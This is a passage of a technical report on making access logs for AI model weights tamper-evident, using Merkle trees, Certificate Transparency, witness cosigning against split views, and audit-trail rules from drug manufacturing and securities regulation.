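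Linking log entries doesn't stop an intruder from deleting the log. Schneier and Kelsey state that cryptography can only make deletion detectable, and that preventing it takes a physical medium such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

### Merkle tree logs

To check one entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, an outside reviewer also needs every later entry. With a billion entries of 512 bytes each, the entry size in Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, that could mean reading 512 gigabytes. The reviewer would also see a great deal that the company might prefer to keep private.

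In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) set a higher standard for untrusted logs by requiring the operator to be able to prove that a particular event is still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. They arranged the entries in a tree of hashes, which keeps both proofs short. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has essentially the same structure. Laurie, Langley and Kasper published its original standard, RFC 6962, as *Certificate Transparency* in 2013, and a revised version, RFC 9162, replaced it in 2021.

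Both versions of the standard include an example with seven entries, numbered here from 0 to 6:

```
                root
              /      \
            /          \
          k              l
        /   \          /   \
       g     h        i     j
      / \   / \      / \    |
     a   b c   d    e   f   |
     |   | |   |    |   |   |
     0   1 2   3    4   5   6
```

The letters a to f and j are the hashes of single entries. Every other letter is the hash of the two values beneath it, so g = H(a, b) and k = H(g, h). Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root. The standard puts a 0 byte in front of an entry and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes before hashing them. Without these bytes, someone could pass off two joined hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

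Suppose entry 3 is Ben's copy of the checkpoint, and a reviewer has that entry and the root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the company sends three more hashes, c, g and l. The reviewer then:

1. hashes entry 3 to get d
2. hashes c and d together to get h
3. hashes g and h together to get k
4. hashes k and l together, and compares the result with the root.

If they match, the log contains the entry exactly as the reviewer received it. The reviewer sees only some hashes derived from the other six entries.

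For a consistency proof, suppose a director saved the root when the log had only entries 0, 1 and 2. That root was H(g, c). The log now has seven entries, and the company sends c, d, g and l. The director hashes g and c together, which should give the old root, then hashes c and d to get h, g and h to get k, and k and l to get the new root. Because the same g and c lead to both roots, the first three entries must be the same in both logs, and the director can check this without seeing any entries.

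The proofs grow slowly, since doubling the log adds only one level to the tree. A billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so an inclusion proof for a log of a billion entries needs at most 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes. A consistency proof can need one more hash, or 992 bytes.

The operator signs the log's size and root, producing a signed tree head that outsiders should keep. It takes up only a few lines of text. An example in Valsorda's *Modern Transparency Logs* contains the log's name, its size of 109,482 entries, the root, and signatures from the log and an outside witness. Valsorda recommends storing the inclusion proof and signed tree head together in a small file that anyone can check offline, which would let a director verify an entry without connecting to the company's systems.

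An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that a list of entries is complete. If a director asks who has read a checkpoint, the company could supply three entries with valid proofs and leave out a fourth, and every proof would still pass. To answer reliably, someone independent has to hold all the entries, recompute the root from them, and search the whole log.

The two versions of the standard also differ on how far people have to trust the operator. The 2013 text calls the logs "untrusted", because anyone who compares roots can catch an operator showing different logs to different people. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, advises treating each log as a trusted third party until people have a way to compare what it shows them. The later text is the better guide for an AI company, because its log has far fewer readers who could compare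 roots.

### Before an entry becomes permanent

A hash protects an entry only from the moment the machine computes it. Before that, an intruder can tamper with the entry in memory, and a busy machine may lose it.

Zhao and colleagues designed Nitro for both problems. Nitro records system calls, which are requests that programs make to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. Many loggers queue these records and process them later, and an intruder who gains control quickly enough can alter the queue. Nitro signs each record immediately, inside the operating system's kernel, and then replaces the signing key. Each processor core has its own key, so the cores don't have to wait for one another.

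They compared it with other loggers on 36-core virtual machines, running seven demanding workloads 30 times each. The table shows the share of log data each system lost.

| Logger | Tamper-evident? | Mail-server simulation | Worst of the seven workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 93.9% | 98.0% |
| eAudit with signatures added | Yes | 35.7% | 52.1% |
| eAudit | No | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0.4% | 2.2% |

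QuickLog2, previously the fastest tamper-evident system, also increased the processor time of the programs it monitored by 16% to 895%, and machines running it often crashed in repeated mail-server tests. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower under stress and 2 to 10 times lower in more ordinary use. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to designing the logging and the cryptography together, and eAudit's poor results when signatures were added to it support this explanation.

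They describe Nitro's losses as near zero. That is fair for system calls, but even a 2% loss matters if the missing record is the one of Ben's copy, and an intruder might deliberately overload the machine to make it drop records. An access log for weights should lose nothing, which is probably achievable because it has far fewer events to record. A variant, Nitro-R, reduces the overhead by a further 34% on average by discarding events repeated within a second. A weights log shouldn't do this unless it keeps totals of the repeated reads.

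Nitro keeps signed records in memory for up to about a second before writing them to disk. Zhao and colleagues reasonably say that an intruder with full control can alter the disk as easily as the memory, so the delay doesn't make tampering easier for that intruder. But a power cut would erase the records still in memory. If the key service had already released a key, the weights would be readable with no record of the release.

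Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much closing this gap slows the system. His prototype records decisions about AI requests and returns a signed receipt for each one. In the fast mode, it hands the record to the operating system and returns a receipt marking the record as not durable, because it may not be on disk yet. In the slower modes, it waits for the disk to confirm the write. On an Apple M4 Pro with four worker threads, the fast mode handled about 27,000 requests a second with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting for the disk cut this to about 242 requests a second and raised the delay to 16 milliseconds. Adding workers didn't help, because the entries have to go into the log one at a time.

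Beshane's figures come from one machine, and he writes that the system's released prototype did not reproduce the performance claimed in an earlier paper. Still, a rate of 242 a second allows almost 21 million key releases a day. Bursts of requests would cause delays. If 10,000 serving machines restarted together, the last would wait about 41 seconds for its key, though writing entries to disk in groups should shorten that. Such a wait seems acceptable for a key to a company's best model.

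Hashing takes little time by comparison. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Python prototype took about 48 millionths of a second per event for the full set of links and trees, mostly on synthetic workloads. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach achieved more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second.

If the disk fails to confirm a write, Beshane's prototype stops accepting requests instead of skipping a sequence number, and when it restarts, it rejects any log with a gap in the sequence. But it would not detect that the whole directory had been replaced with an older copy unless a client still held a later receipt.

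Certificate Transparency logs handle the delay by immediately returning a signed timestamp, which commits the log to adding the certificate to its tree within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. After that period, anyone with the timestamp can request an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply one, the timestamp is evidence that the log broke its commitment. A key service could similarly require a signed receipt from the log before it releases a key, and send a copy of the receipt to the custodian.

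Management can change an entry without detection until someone outside the company holds a signed tree head that covers it. If the log records one event a second and the company publishes a tree head after every 1,000 events, the company has up to 17 minutes to rewrite the newest entries. It could also deliberately delay publication while it decides what to do about an awkward entry. Recipients should therefore know when to expect the next tree head and ask why if it is late.

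### Whom each method requires people to trust

Companies can buy or build many kinds of tamper-evident storage. It is more useful to compare them by who could still falsify the record than by the word "immutable", which vendors tend to use for all of them.

| Method | Who must be trusted | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or ledger database run by the company | The company | Not rebuilding the whole log |
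| Forward-secure log | The holder of the first key, and the logging machine | Keeping that key secret; destroying the later ones |
| Write-once storage | Whoever controls the device, and its maker | Not replacing or bypassing it |
| Cloud provider's log validation | The provider | Recording honestly and protecting its signing key |
| Time-stamping authority | The authority | Giving the correct time and protecting its signing key |
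| Signed tree heads held outside the company | At least one of the holders | Keeping them and comparing them with later ones |
| Public blockchain | The network as a whole | Staying available and not reversing old records |

Write-once storage, familiar from the record-keeping rules for securities brokers, is the only method in the table designed to prevent deletion as well as reveal it, so it belongs in most systems. But Crosby and Wallach noted that its security depends on the device working correctly, and many products are ordinary hard disks with software that blocks overwriting. An insider with physical access and full privileges may be able to bypass the software or swap the disk for one with a different history. Outsiders who hold signed tree heads would notice the swap.

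Cloud providers offer a similar service. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in customers' cloud accounts, produces linked digest files that customers can use to check their logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that customers must trust Amazon, and that the method fails when Amazon is a party to the dispute. If an AI company rents its machines, its administrators at least don't control the provider. The provider is a weaker check on management if it owns shares in the company or depends on it for revenue.

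A ledger database keeps old versions of its records and links the changes with hashes. Engineers can search it like any other database and don't have to build a hash tree. The company that runs the database still has to be trusted, because it can build a new one with a different history. Exporting the latest hash to someone else protects against this.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest that each logging machine record the others' current hashes in its own log. To hide a change to one log, an administrator then has to rewrite several, which is a serious obstacle for someone who runs only some of the machines. Management can give orders to everyone who runs them, so management still needs an outside check.

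Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for using a blockchain, a public record that many independent computers maintain. Their prototype stores the root of each batch of events on one. They say that every other method requires the two sides of a dispute to have agreed in advance whose key or log to trust. A root on a public blockchain needs no such agreement and survives if the company fails, and anyone with an entry and its proof can check the entry against the root. In their tests, only the version with a blockchain detected a forked log.

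That last result is weak evidence that a blockchain is needed. The test compared the roots of the forked log with roots that the blockchain had stored earlier, and a director who had kept their own copy of the earlier roots would have found the same mismatch. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against signed digests or time-stamping authorities. They accept that write-once storage is enough for internal audit, and that a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

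An AI company usually knows who its directors, regulators and evaluators are, so it can send each of them a signed tree head every hour. It can also print one in a newspaper. Using a blockchain also requires some agreement with readers, because they have to learn which account belongs to the company. The blockchain stores only the roots, so someone still has to keep the log entries.

One advantage of a blockchain is that everyone reads the same list of roots. A company that sends tree heads privately could send different ones to different people, who would have to compare what they received to find out. A blockchain could also help if the reviewers are rival governments that would not accept one another's custodian.

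Price is unlikely to determine whether a company publishes its roots on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing 1,000 roots would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it, assuming typical fees and a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency. At those rates, publishing one root an hour for a year would cost about $60,000 on Ethereum or $20 on the cheaper network. For $20, a company might as well publish its roots on the cheaper network too, provided it still sends them to people who will check them.

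## Stopping a company from showing different logs to different readers

Signed tree heads protect a log only if all its readers receive the same ones. A company that sends them privately can keep two logs and give each reader tree heads and proofs from only one. This is called a split view, and a reader can't detect it by checking only their own copy.

Suppose management wants to hide from the board that Ben downloaded a checkpoint on Monday. The security team needs the true log for its work, so the company builds a second log for the board. The roots in this example are invented and shortened.

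| Entry | Security team's log | Board's log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 09:00 Ana reads the checkpoint | 09:00 Ana reads the checkpoint |
| 1 | 11:00 A serving machine loads it | 11:00 A serving machine loads it |
| 2 | 14:00 Ben downloads it to a portable drive | 16:00 Carla removes Ben's permission |
| 3 | 16:00 Carla removes Ben's permission | 18:00 A serving machine loads it |
| Signed root | a9 | b7 |

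The company invented the 18:00 load to keep the two logs the same length. If a director asks for proof that entry 2 is in the log, the company can supply a valid one. On Tuesday, a consistency proof will show that the board's log has only grown. The security team's checks pass too, because each log is a correctly built Merkle tree with a genuine signature on its root.

From then on, the company has to maintain two separate logs and add every later event to both, because no consistency proof can connect one to the other. If the director and the head of security ever compare their tree heads for Monday evening, they will find two different roots for a log of four entries, both signed with the company's key.

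### Why a private log is more exposed

A public log has many readers, and its operator doesn't know most of them. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 organisations that monitor the Certificate Transparency logs, and anyone else can request the latest tree head from any network address. An operator who shows one reader a false log runs a real risk that the reader will compare it with another reader's copy.

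A log of access to model weights might have five readers, and the company knows who they are, so it can prepare a different log for each one. It can also influence whether they talk to each other. An evaluator's contract may forbid discussing the work, and a director may feel awkward about contacting the security team without telling the chief executive. A reader who joined last month also has no older tree heads to compare.

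Five people, however, can compare roots easily. At each board meeting, the director, the head of security and the outside reviewer could check that they have the same root for an agreed log size. They should compare all 64 characters, because a company could try harmless variations of a false log until the first few characters matched. This costs nothing, and a company should do it whatever else it installs. But people may forget to compare, and the head of security, who takes orders from management, may bring the root shown to the board instead of the root of the true log.

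### How Certificate Transparency dealt with split views

Certificate Transparency has faced this problem from the start. An attacker with a false certificate for a bank's website can impersonate the bank. The logs are meant to let the bank, or a monitor working for it, find such certificates. But a log operator helping the attacker could show the victim's browser a log that contains the false certificate and show the monitor one that doesn't.

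The designers expected readers to compare notes, which they called gossip. The idea was that all clients would exchange signed tree heads by some method that a later document would define. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, proposed three methods:

- A browser returns the logs' signed promises to the website they came from, and the website passes them to auditors.
- Browsers leave tree heads at the websites they visit and pick up those that other browsers have left.
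- A browser sends what it has seen directly to an auditor that its user trusts.

Privacy was the main difficulty. Sharing a log's promise to include a certificate reveals which website the person visited. Even a tree head can identify someone if few other people have it, so Nordberg and colleagues wanted browsers to share only recent tree heads, and none from logs that issued them too often. Their draft expired in July 2018. The standards body abandoned the work and no browser is known to have implemented gossip, according to *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork. Unlike monitors, browsers have no natural way to find one another. Monitors were still slow to start exchanging tree heads. The monitoring company SSLMate was only the second organisation to offer this when it began in March 2017, according to agwa.name.

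Google's browser, Chrome, relied on more than one log instead. At first it required every certificate to be in at least one log run by Google, but it dropped this rule on 15 April 2022, according to a later update to Hardenize (2021). By late 2023 it accepted certificates recorded in any two approved logs, or any three if the certificate was valid for more than 180 days. An attacker therefore needs help from more than one log operator. This makes an attack harder, but Kong and colleagues point out that certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates, choose which approved logs to use, and a corrupt authority can choose corrupt logs.

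Chrome also checks a small sample of connections to see whether Google already knows about the certificate. It normally uses a query that doesn't reveal exactly which certificate it is asking about. Chrome skips this check for users who have turned off Safe Browsing, its protection against dangerous sites (DeBlasio, 2023, *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?*). The check can uncover a hidden certificate only after the browser has accepted it, and everyone has to trust Google to do it properly. Educated Guesswork concludes that the logs mostly work as a second signature on each certificate, but are much more complex than that requires. The same post still calls them very useful because they have exposed serious mistakes and led browsers to stop trusting several certificate authorities.

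Logs have also failed because of ordinary faults. In 2023 a flipped bit in one entry forced DigiCert to retire a log, and an outage made Cloudflare's log miss its deadline for thousands of certificates. An operator can't correct a damaged entry without changing a root that it has already signed. An AI company should therefore decide in advance how it will close a damaged log and open a new one, and who will examine the old one. Otherwise the company could easily blame missing entries on a disk failure.

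*CTng*, a prototype that Kong and colleagues presented in February 2026, returns to the idea of comparing notes but gives the job to monitors instead of browsers. It works in fixed periods:

1. Each log sends its new signed tree head to every monitor.
2. A monitor forwards the first valid tree head it receives to the other monitors.
3. It then waits long enough for any conflicting tree head to reach it.
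4. If none arrives and the entries match the root, it adds its share of a joint signature.
5. Browsers accept the tree head once *f* + 1 monitors have signed, where *f* is the largest number of monitors that might be dishonest.

At least one of any *f* + 1 signatures comes from an honest monitor that looked for a conflict. If a log sends out two versions, its signatures on them give the monitors proof. If it sends nothing by the deadline, *f* + 1 monitors can jointly sign an accusation. Such an accusation would be useful to overseers, because a company that wants to hide something may stop sending tree heads.

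Kong and colleagues ran the basic version with 32 monitors, up to eight of which could be faulty, and it could process certificates faster than the world currently issues them. The design assumes that messages between honest monitors arrive within a known time, and that there are at least 2*f* + 1 monitors, where *f* is the maximum number that can be faulty. Five board members and evaluators could probably meet both conditions more easily than the web could, but each would have to run a server that receives every entry.

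### Witness cosigning step by step

Witness cosigning requires much less of the outside parties. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Keeping Authorities “Honest or Bust” with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, mainly as a defence against stolen keys. A thief with an authority's signing key can sign a false statement and show it only to one victim. But if the victim's software also requires signatures from many independent witnesses, the thief must either control those witnesses or show them the statement. In tests, their prototype collected signatures from more than 8,000 witnesses in under two seconds. Adding it to a Certificate Transparency log server took 315 lines of code.

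A company's access log needs only a handful of witnesses, and for that purpose there is a simpler protocol from C2SP, an open project that publishes cryptographic specifications. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, each witness keeps the size and root of the last tree head it signed for each log. Suppose a witness last signed a company's log at 1,000 entries, and the log now has 1,060:

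1. The company sends the witness the old size, a consistency proof from 1,000 entries to 1,060, and the new signed tree head.
2. The witness checks that it knows the log and that the company's signature is valid.
3. It compares the old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses and replies with the size it has, so that the company can send the right proof.
4. It checks the consistency proof. If the log hasn't grown, it checks instead that the root is the same as before.
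5. It saves the new size and root.
6. It signs the tree head together with the current time, and returns this signature, called a cosignature.

An honest witness that signed the security team's log on Monday evening will refuse to sign the board's version, because it recorded a9 as the root for four entries and the company is now presenting b7 for the same four-entry size. Adding a fifth entry to the board's log doesn't help the company, since it can't construct a valid consistency proof from a9. The witness may keep the failed request, which includes the company's signature and could later serve as evidence.

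The witness must save its record before signing, and it must check each request and save the new record in a single step. Otherwise, if it is at 1,000 entries and checks requests for 1,060 and 1,100 at almost the same moment, it could save 1,100 first and 1,060 second. Its record would then be missing the last 40 entries, and the company could get it to sign a different 40. Restoring a witness from an old backup has the same effect, so an administrator with the kind of access Joshua Schulte had could make it sign two different histories without needing its key.

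A reader then checks four things:

- the entry and its inclusion proof lead to the root in the tree head
- the company's signature is valid
- at least *k* of the *n* witnesses on the reader's list have signed
- their signatures are recent.

Cosignatures carry timestamps to prevent a less obvious attack, which Sigsum (2021), a project that designs public logs of signatures, described in a design note. A company might keep showing a director last week's tree head, or pass on new ones very slowly. The director's copy would be genuine and fully cosigned, but wouldn't yet include Ben's download. Neither the company nor any witness would have signed anything false, so there would be no misconduct to prove afterwards. The attack fails if the director accepts only cosignatures less than an hour old, because a witness that has signed a larger log won't put a new timestamp on a smaller one. When the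 log has no new entries, the company can still get fresh cosignatures by resubmitting the same size and root.

The C2SP protocol does not yet explain how people who monitor a log can be sure of getting the latest version. Its text has only a "TODO" for this. For a private log, the witnesses could send their latest cosigned tree heads directly to the directors and reviewers, which is easy with few recipients.

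### How many signatures to require

Suppose *d* of the *n* witnesses are dishonest and will sign anything. The others will sign only one of two conflicting logs. The most signatures the company can collect for both logs is therefore (*n* − *d*) + 2*d*, or *n* + *d*. To convince two readers, it needs *k* signatures on each log, which makes 2*k* in total. So a split view is possible only if

*d* ≥ 2*k* − *n*

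With seven witnesses and five required signatures, the company needs at least 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting logs signed. If readers required only three signatures, it would need none, because it could show one log to three witnesses and the other to three different ones.

Requiring more signatures makes the system safer but easier to interrupt, because readers can't accept a new tree head if more than *n* − *k* witnesses are offline or refuse to sign. The last column in this table assumes that each of the seven witnesses works 99% of the time and that their failures are unrelated.

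| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be missing | Expected time per year without enough signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 11 seconds |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 18 minutes |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 18 hours |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 25 days |

Requiring signatures from five of seven witnesses is a good choice. It also matches a rule that Syta and colleagues cite from research on distributed systems: 3*f* + 1 participants are needed to withstand *f* arbitrary failures. With seven witnesses, *f* is two, so two dishonest witnesses can neither create a split view nor block the log by refusing to sign.

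With seven monitors, *CTng* needs only four signatures and can withstand three dishonest monitors, while four signatures from seven witnesses would let a single dishonest witness create a split view. *CTng* is more resistant because its monitors compare what they have received before signing, whereas witnesses never contact each other. But witnesses can work without a network between them or a limit on delays, which is probably worth requiring a fifth signature.

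An outage among the witnesses shouldn't stop a company from serving its models. The key service can release keys as soon as the company's own log has safely stored the entry, and the witnesses can cosign it within the next few minutes.

All readers also need the same list of witnesses. If the company gives the director a list of seven witnesses and the reviewer a list with no witnesses in common, it can maintain two logs even if every witness is honest. For public logs, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin et al., 2026) similarly says that if a browser accepts a signature from any one of three parties, monitors should look at the tree heads of all three.

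*Merkle Tree Certificates*, the draft design for the web's next certificate system, replaces the current requirement for several separate logs with a quorum of cosigners. Google plans to start using it in 2027, according to Feisty Duck (2026). People with more than a decade's experience of split views chose this form of witness cosigning, which is encouraging for anyone considering it for an access log, though the system hasn't yet run at full scale.

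### The flaw in sigstore-go

The reader's software has to count signatures correctly. In 2026, sigstore-go, a widely available library that programs use to check Sigstore signatures, was found to count them incorrectly. Users could set it to require evidence from two or more logs, to stop an attacker who controlled only one.

The library counted valid entries instead of separate logs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) explains that one compromised log could therefore meet the requirement alone by forging several entries with different positions. A similar mistake affected the library's count of promises from Certificate Transparency logs. Every version before 1.2.0 had the flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), a record in a public vulnerability database, rates a medium 5.9. Sigstore's main command-line tool, Cosign, was unaffected only because it never required more than one log.

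A program that counts cosignatures could easily make the same mistake. In the C2SP protocol, a witness may return several signatures at once, for instance while changing key types. The specification's example reply contains three signature lines from one witness service, two of them under the same name. If a reader's software counted lines, two such replies would be enough to reach five. The software should count organisations instead, and a company should test it by submitting five valid signatures from one witness and checking that it rejects them.

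### Choosing witnesses for a private log

A witness doesn't need to read the log. It receives the log's name and size, the root and the hashes in the consistency proof. None of these shows who accessed which weights, though the size does reveal something about how busy the company is. An August 2026 draft posted by the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, describes much the same arrangement, in which an organisation keeps its log private and sends signed tree heads to outside witnesses. The log's entries are typically just hashes of signed records.

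Since witnesses learn so little, a company can approach organisations that it would never let into its systems:

- An auditing firm has professional rules on independence and experience of keeping evidence, but the company pays its fees.
- An insurer that would have to pay for a theft has good reason to want an honest log.
- A rival laboratory is unlikely to help with a cover-up. It might be less reliable about signing promptly, and it would learn how fast the log grows. Two laboratories could witness each other's logs.
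- A public institute or university has no commercial tie to the company, though it may depend on the government for money.

The witness organisations should have little in common. If five of seven signatures are required, three witnesses willing to sign both versions of the log are enough for a split view, so a list with three firms that depend on the company for much of their income has no real margin of safety. It would be better for the board and outside reviewers to choose the witnesses than for management to. Kong and colleagues criticise certificate authorities' freedom to choose their own logs as one of several weaknesses.

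The witnesses also need to be technically independent. If all seven run the same program on the same cloud provider, one bug or one dishonest administrator could affect them all. Each should keep its own signing key and run its own machine, and at least some should use different software. The 99% figure in the table is much too high if a single outage can take down four witnesses.

The public witness networks are not ready to provide this service. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes an attempt to start a global network with dedicated devices called ArmoredWitnesses. Google runs a development witness, which it tells people not to rely on for any reason, and a staging witness, which it monitors without alerting staff out of hours. It is still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks offers a testing witness, which it promises to support until December 2029,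 and a staging witness. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its own witness has decent odds of hitting bugs.

These services are useful for trying out the protocol. For a real access log, a company should sign agreements with its own witnesses that cover response times, backups, key changes and what happens when a witness refuses to sign. A refusal should be reported directly to the board and outside reviewers, because otherwise only management would hear of it.

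### What witnesses do not check

A witness that receives only hashes can't check whether the entries are true. If the log records that Ana downloaded the checkpoint when Ben did, all seven witnesses will still sign it. Syta and colleagues accept that even witnesses who can read a statement often lack the information to judge it. In their example, only the certificate authority may know whether a key belongs to the person named. But they argue that witnesses deter an attacker who depends on secrecy, because the false statement has to go on record, where someone may later recognise it. For a private log, this works only if someone with access to the entries, such as an outside reviewer, reads them.

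Witnesses also cannot tell whether the log is complete. If Ben's copy was never logged, the board and the security team could receive identical logs that omit it, and every tree head could still have five valid cosignatures.

Ordinary witnesses don't preserve the entries either. Benjamin and colleagues distinguish a cosigner that checks only consistency, which takes few resources to run, from a mirror, which also stores a copy of the log. If a company destroys its log, seven ordinary witnesses can prove that it once had 1,060 entries but can't recover any of them.

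## How compulsory audit trails work in drug making and securities trading

Witnesses can make it hard for a company to keep two logs, but getting it to keep one at all, and to record everything in it, takes a rule and someone to enforce it. Drug makers and stockbrokers have worked under such rules for decades, and people in both industries have had strong financial reasons to falsify their records.

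### Drug makers' computer records

Before a drug maker sells a batch, its laboratory tests samples for strength and purity. An instrument called a chromatograph separates each sample into its ingredients, and a computer converts the instrument's signal into a number. If the number falls outside the permitted range, the company may have to destroy the batch. An analyst can avoid this by repeating the test until it passes and deleting the failed results, or by adjusting how the computer processes the signal.

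21 CFR Part 11, a US regulation from 1997, sets the conditions under which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts electronic records in place of paper. The text on eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires the computer itself to record the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not obscure the earlier value. Only authorised people may use the system, and the company must be able to give inspectors complete copies. Each electronic signature must belong to only one person.

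Suppose an analyst measures a tablet at 94.1% of its labelled strength, below the 95% minimum, and someone later changes the result to 95.3%. In a proper audit trail, an inspector can still see the 94.1%, when it was changed and which account changed it.

The FDA's rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, doesn't require a log entry when someone only reads a record. Drug regulators worry much more about false results than stolen ones. An AI company that adopted the rule's wording unchanged would log the creation of every checkpoint but not who read it, so it would miss the first step of most thefts.

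The FDA has said since 2003 that it will use discretion in enforcing parts of the regulation, including the audit-trail provisions. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a software vendor's guide, notes that this discretion doesn't extend to the underlying manufacturing rules, which require complete laboratory data. FDA warning letters usually cite those rules instead.

The European Union's equivalent of Part 11 is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice. The 2011 version lets a company decide, based on a risk assessment, whether a system needs an audit trail. If the system has one, the company must review it regularly and document the reason for each change or deletion. Annex 11 is therefore weaker than Part 11 on keeping a trail but stronger on reviewing it. The FDA partly closed the gap on review with its 2018 guidance, which advises companies to review changes to critical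 data before approving the record they belong to.

Regulators are now rewriting Annex 11. They published a draft on 7 July 2025, took comments until 7 October and planned to issue final texts from 2026, according to *Annex 11 Draft*, an early analysis. NSF, a standards and consulting organisation, says the draft is 19 pages long, up from five, and has separate sections on audit trails and on identity and access management. GMP Publishing reported around mid-2026 that the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. The 2011 version applies until a final text replaces it.

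The draft revision of Annex 11 would require companies to record everything users do on the systems it covers, protect that record from tampering, and review it as part of daily work. This summary comes from Qualitest, which sells software-testing services, so the final wording may be less demanding. Recording all user activity would still bring Annex 11 much closer to what an AI company needs.

### What FDA inspectors found

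In 2005 FDA investigators at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, compared its paper test reports with the data on its laboratory computers and found that staff had been replacing failing results with passing ones. The company's quality department hadn't been comparing the two, and earlier FDA inspections had missed the practice too. Able recalled all its products and filed for bankruptcy within months.

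The FDA's May 2014 warning letter to Sun Pharmaceutical about a factory in Karkhadi, India, describes most of the ways an audit trail can fail. Laboratory staff often ran unofficial tests, disregarded the results and reported those of later tests. In one case they tested a sample six times and deleted the data. The audit trail was switched off on two types of instrument, and analysts shared logins on several others. The official reports contained only the results staff had chosen to keep, so inspectors had to examine the computers directly.

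According to the FDA's warning letter of July 2013, inspectors at a Wockhardt factory in Waluj, also in India, found torn, unofficial records in the rubbish. These covered about 75 batches of injectable drugs, many of which had failed a visual check according to the torn pages but passed it according to the official ones. An electronic trail would not have shown this, because staff had written the true results on paper and thrown them away.

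In all three cases, inspectors found the falsification by comparing the official record with other evidence. They could do this because they had a legal right to enter the laboratory, examine the computers and look through the waste. They could also have tested the drugs. If a company had turned them away, the FDA could have blocked the factory's products from entering the United States.

### Stockbrokers' records and the write-once rule

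Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires brokers to keep records of their business. From 1997, brokers that stored these records electronically had to use write-once storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting or erasing them. In 2016 the brokers' self-regulator, FINRA, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for storing records in a form that staff could alter.

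Brokers long saw little benefit in write-once copies, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2022). They typically kept the copies separate from the systems their staff used, and regulators rarely needed them. Another law firm, Goodwin (2022), expected SEC staff to keep requesting firms' ordinary business records and to ask for a protected original only when they believed they needed one.

In October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative for brokers, with a compliance date of 3 May 2023. A broker may keep records in ordinary storage if an audit trail lets it re-create the original and every interim version (Dechert, *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement*, 2022). The trail must include every change and deletion, with its time and, where applicable, the person who made it.

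The SEC's new audit-trail requirement covers changes to a document only after it becomes a required record. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) gives the example of the daily list of purchases and sales that a broker has to keep. The audit trail doesn't have to include each update to that list as trades come in during the day. An AI company could likewise treat a nightly summary of access as the official record. Someone could then copy a checkpoint at 14:00 and edit the log at 15:00 without breaking any rule about altering records. A mandate for access logs should therefore define each access event as a record from the moment it happens.

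The 2022 amendment doesn't require the broker to use hashes or to send anything outside the firm for comparison. The broker runs the audit trail, so the SEC has to trust the broker not to rebuild it.

### A person who promises to hand over the records

Another safeguard in Rule 17a-4 would be useful for a log of access to weights. Under the old version, a broker using electronic storage had to engage a third party who could access and download its records, according to Mayer Brown (2022). The third party filed a written undertaking to give those records to the regulator. The SEC could therefore request them from the third party if the broker refused to cooperate or collapsed.

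Since the amendment, one of the broker's own executive officers may give the undertaking instead. According to the SEC's guide, this officer can appoint up to three specialists to help. Whoever signs must be able to access the records independently, directly or through a specialist who reports to them.

Brokers had reason to welcome this change, because an outsider with access to everything is a security risk. An AI company could make the same argument about its logs. But an executive officer is part of management, so the change weakens the safeguard when management wants to hide something. The SEC can punish a broker's officer who breaks the promise, which probably keeps most of them honest. An officer who broke the same promise to an AI company's board would risk at most their job, and keeping the promise might put their job at risk too. An outside party is the better choice for logs of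 access to weights, particularly if it receives entries as they are written.

Good storage could not protect records that brokers never captured. Staff at many large firms discussed business in text messages and WhatsApp chats on their own phones, and these messages never reached the firms' archives. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms for failing to keep such messages, some of them sent by supervisors.

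### One log for the whole stock market

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9%. Regulators had to assemble the sequence of orders from many separate sources, and their joint report took almost five months.

The SEC proposed a single database of orders and trades on 26 May, less than three weeks after the crash. Staff could hardly have drafted such a rule from scratch in that time, so the crash probably sped up work already under way. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) describes the database as meant to help prevent another such crash.

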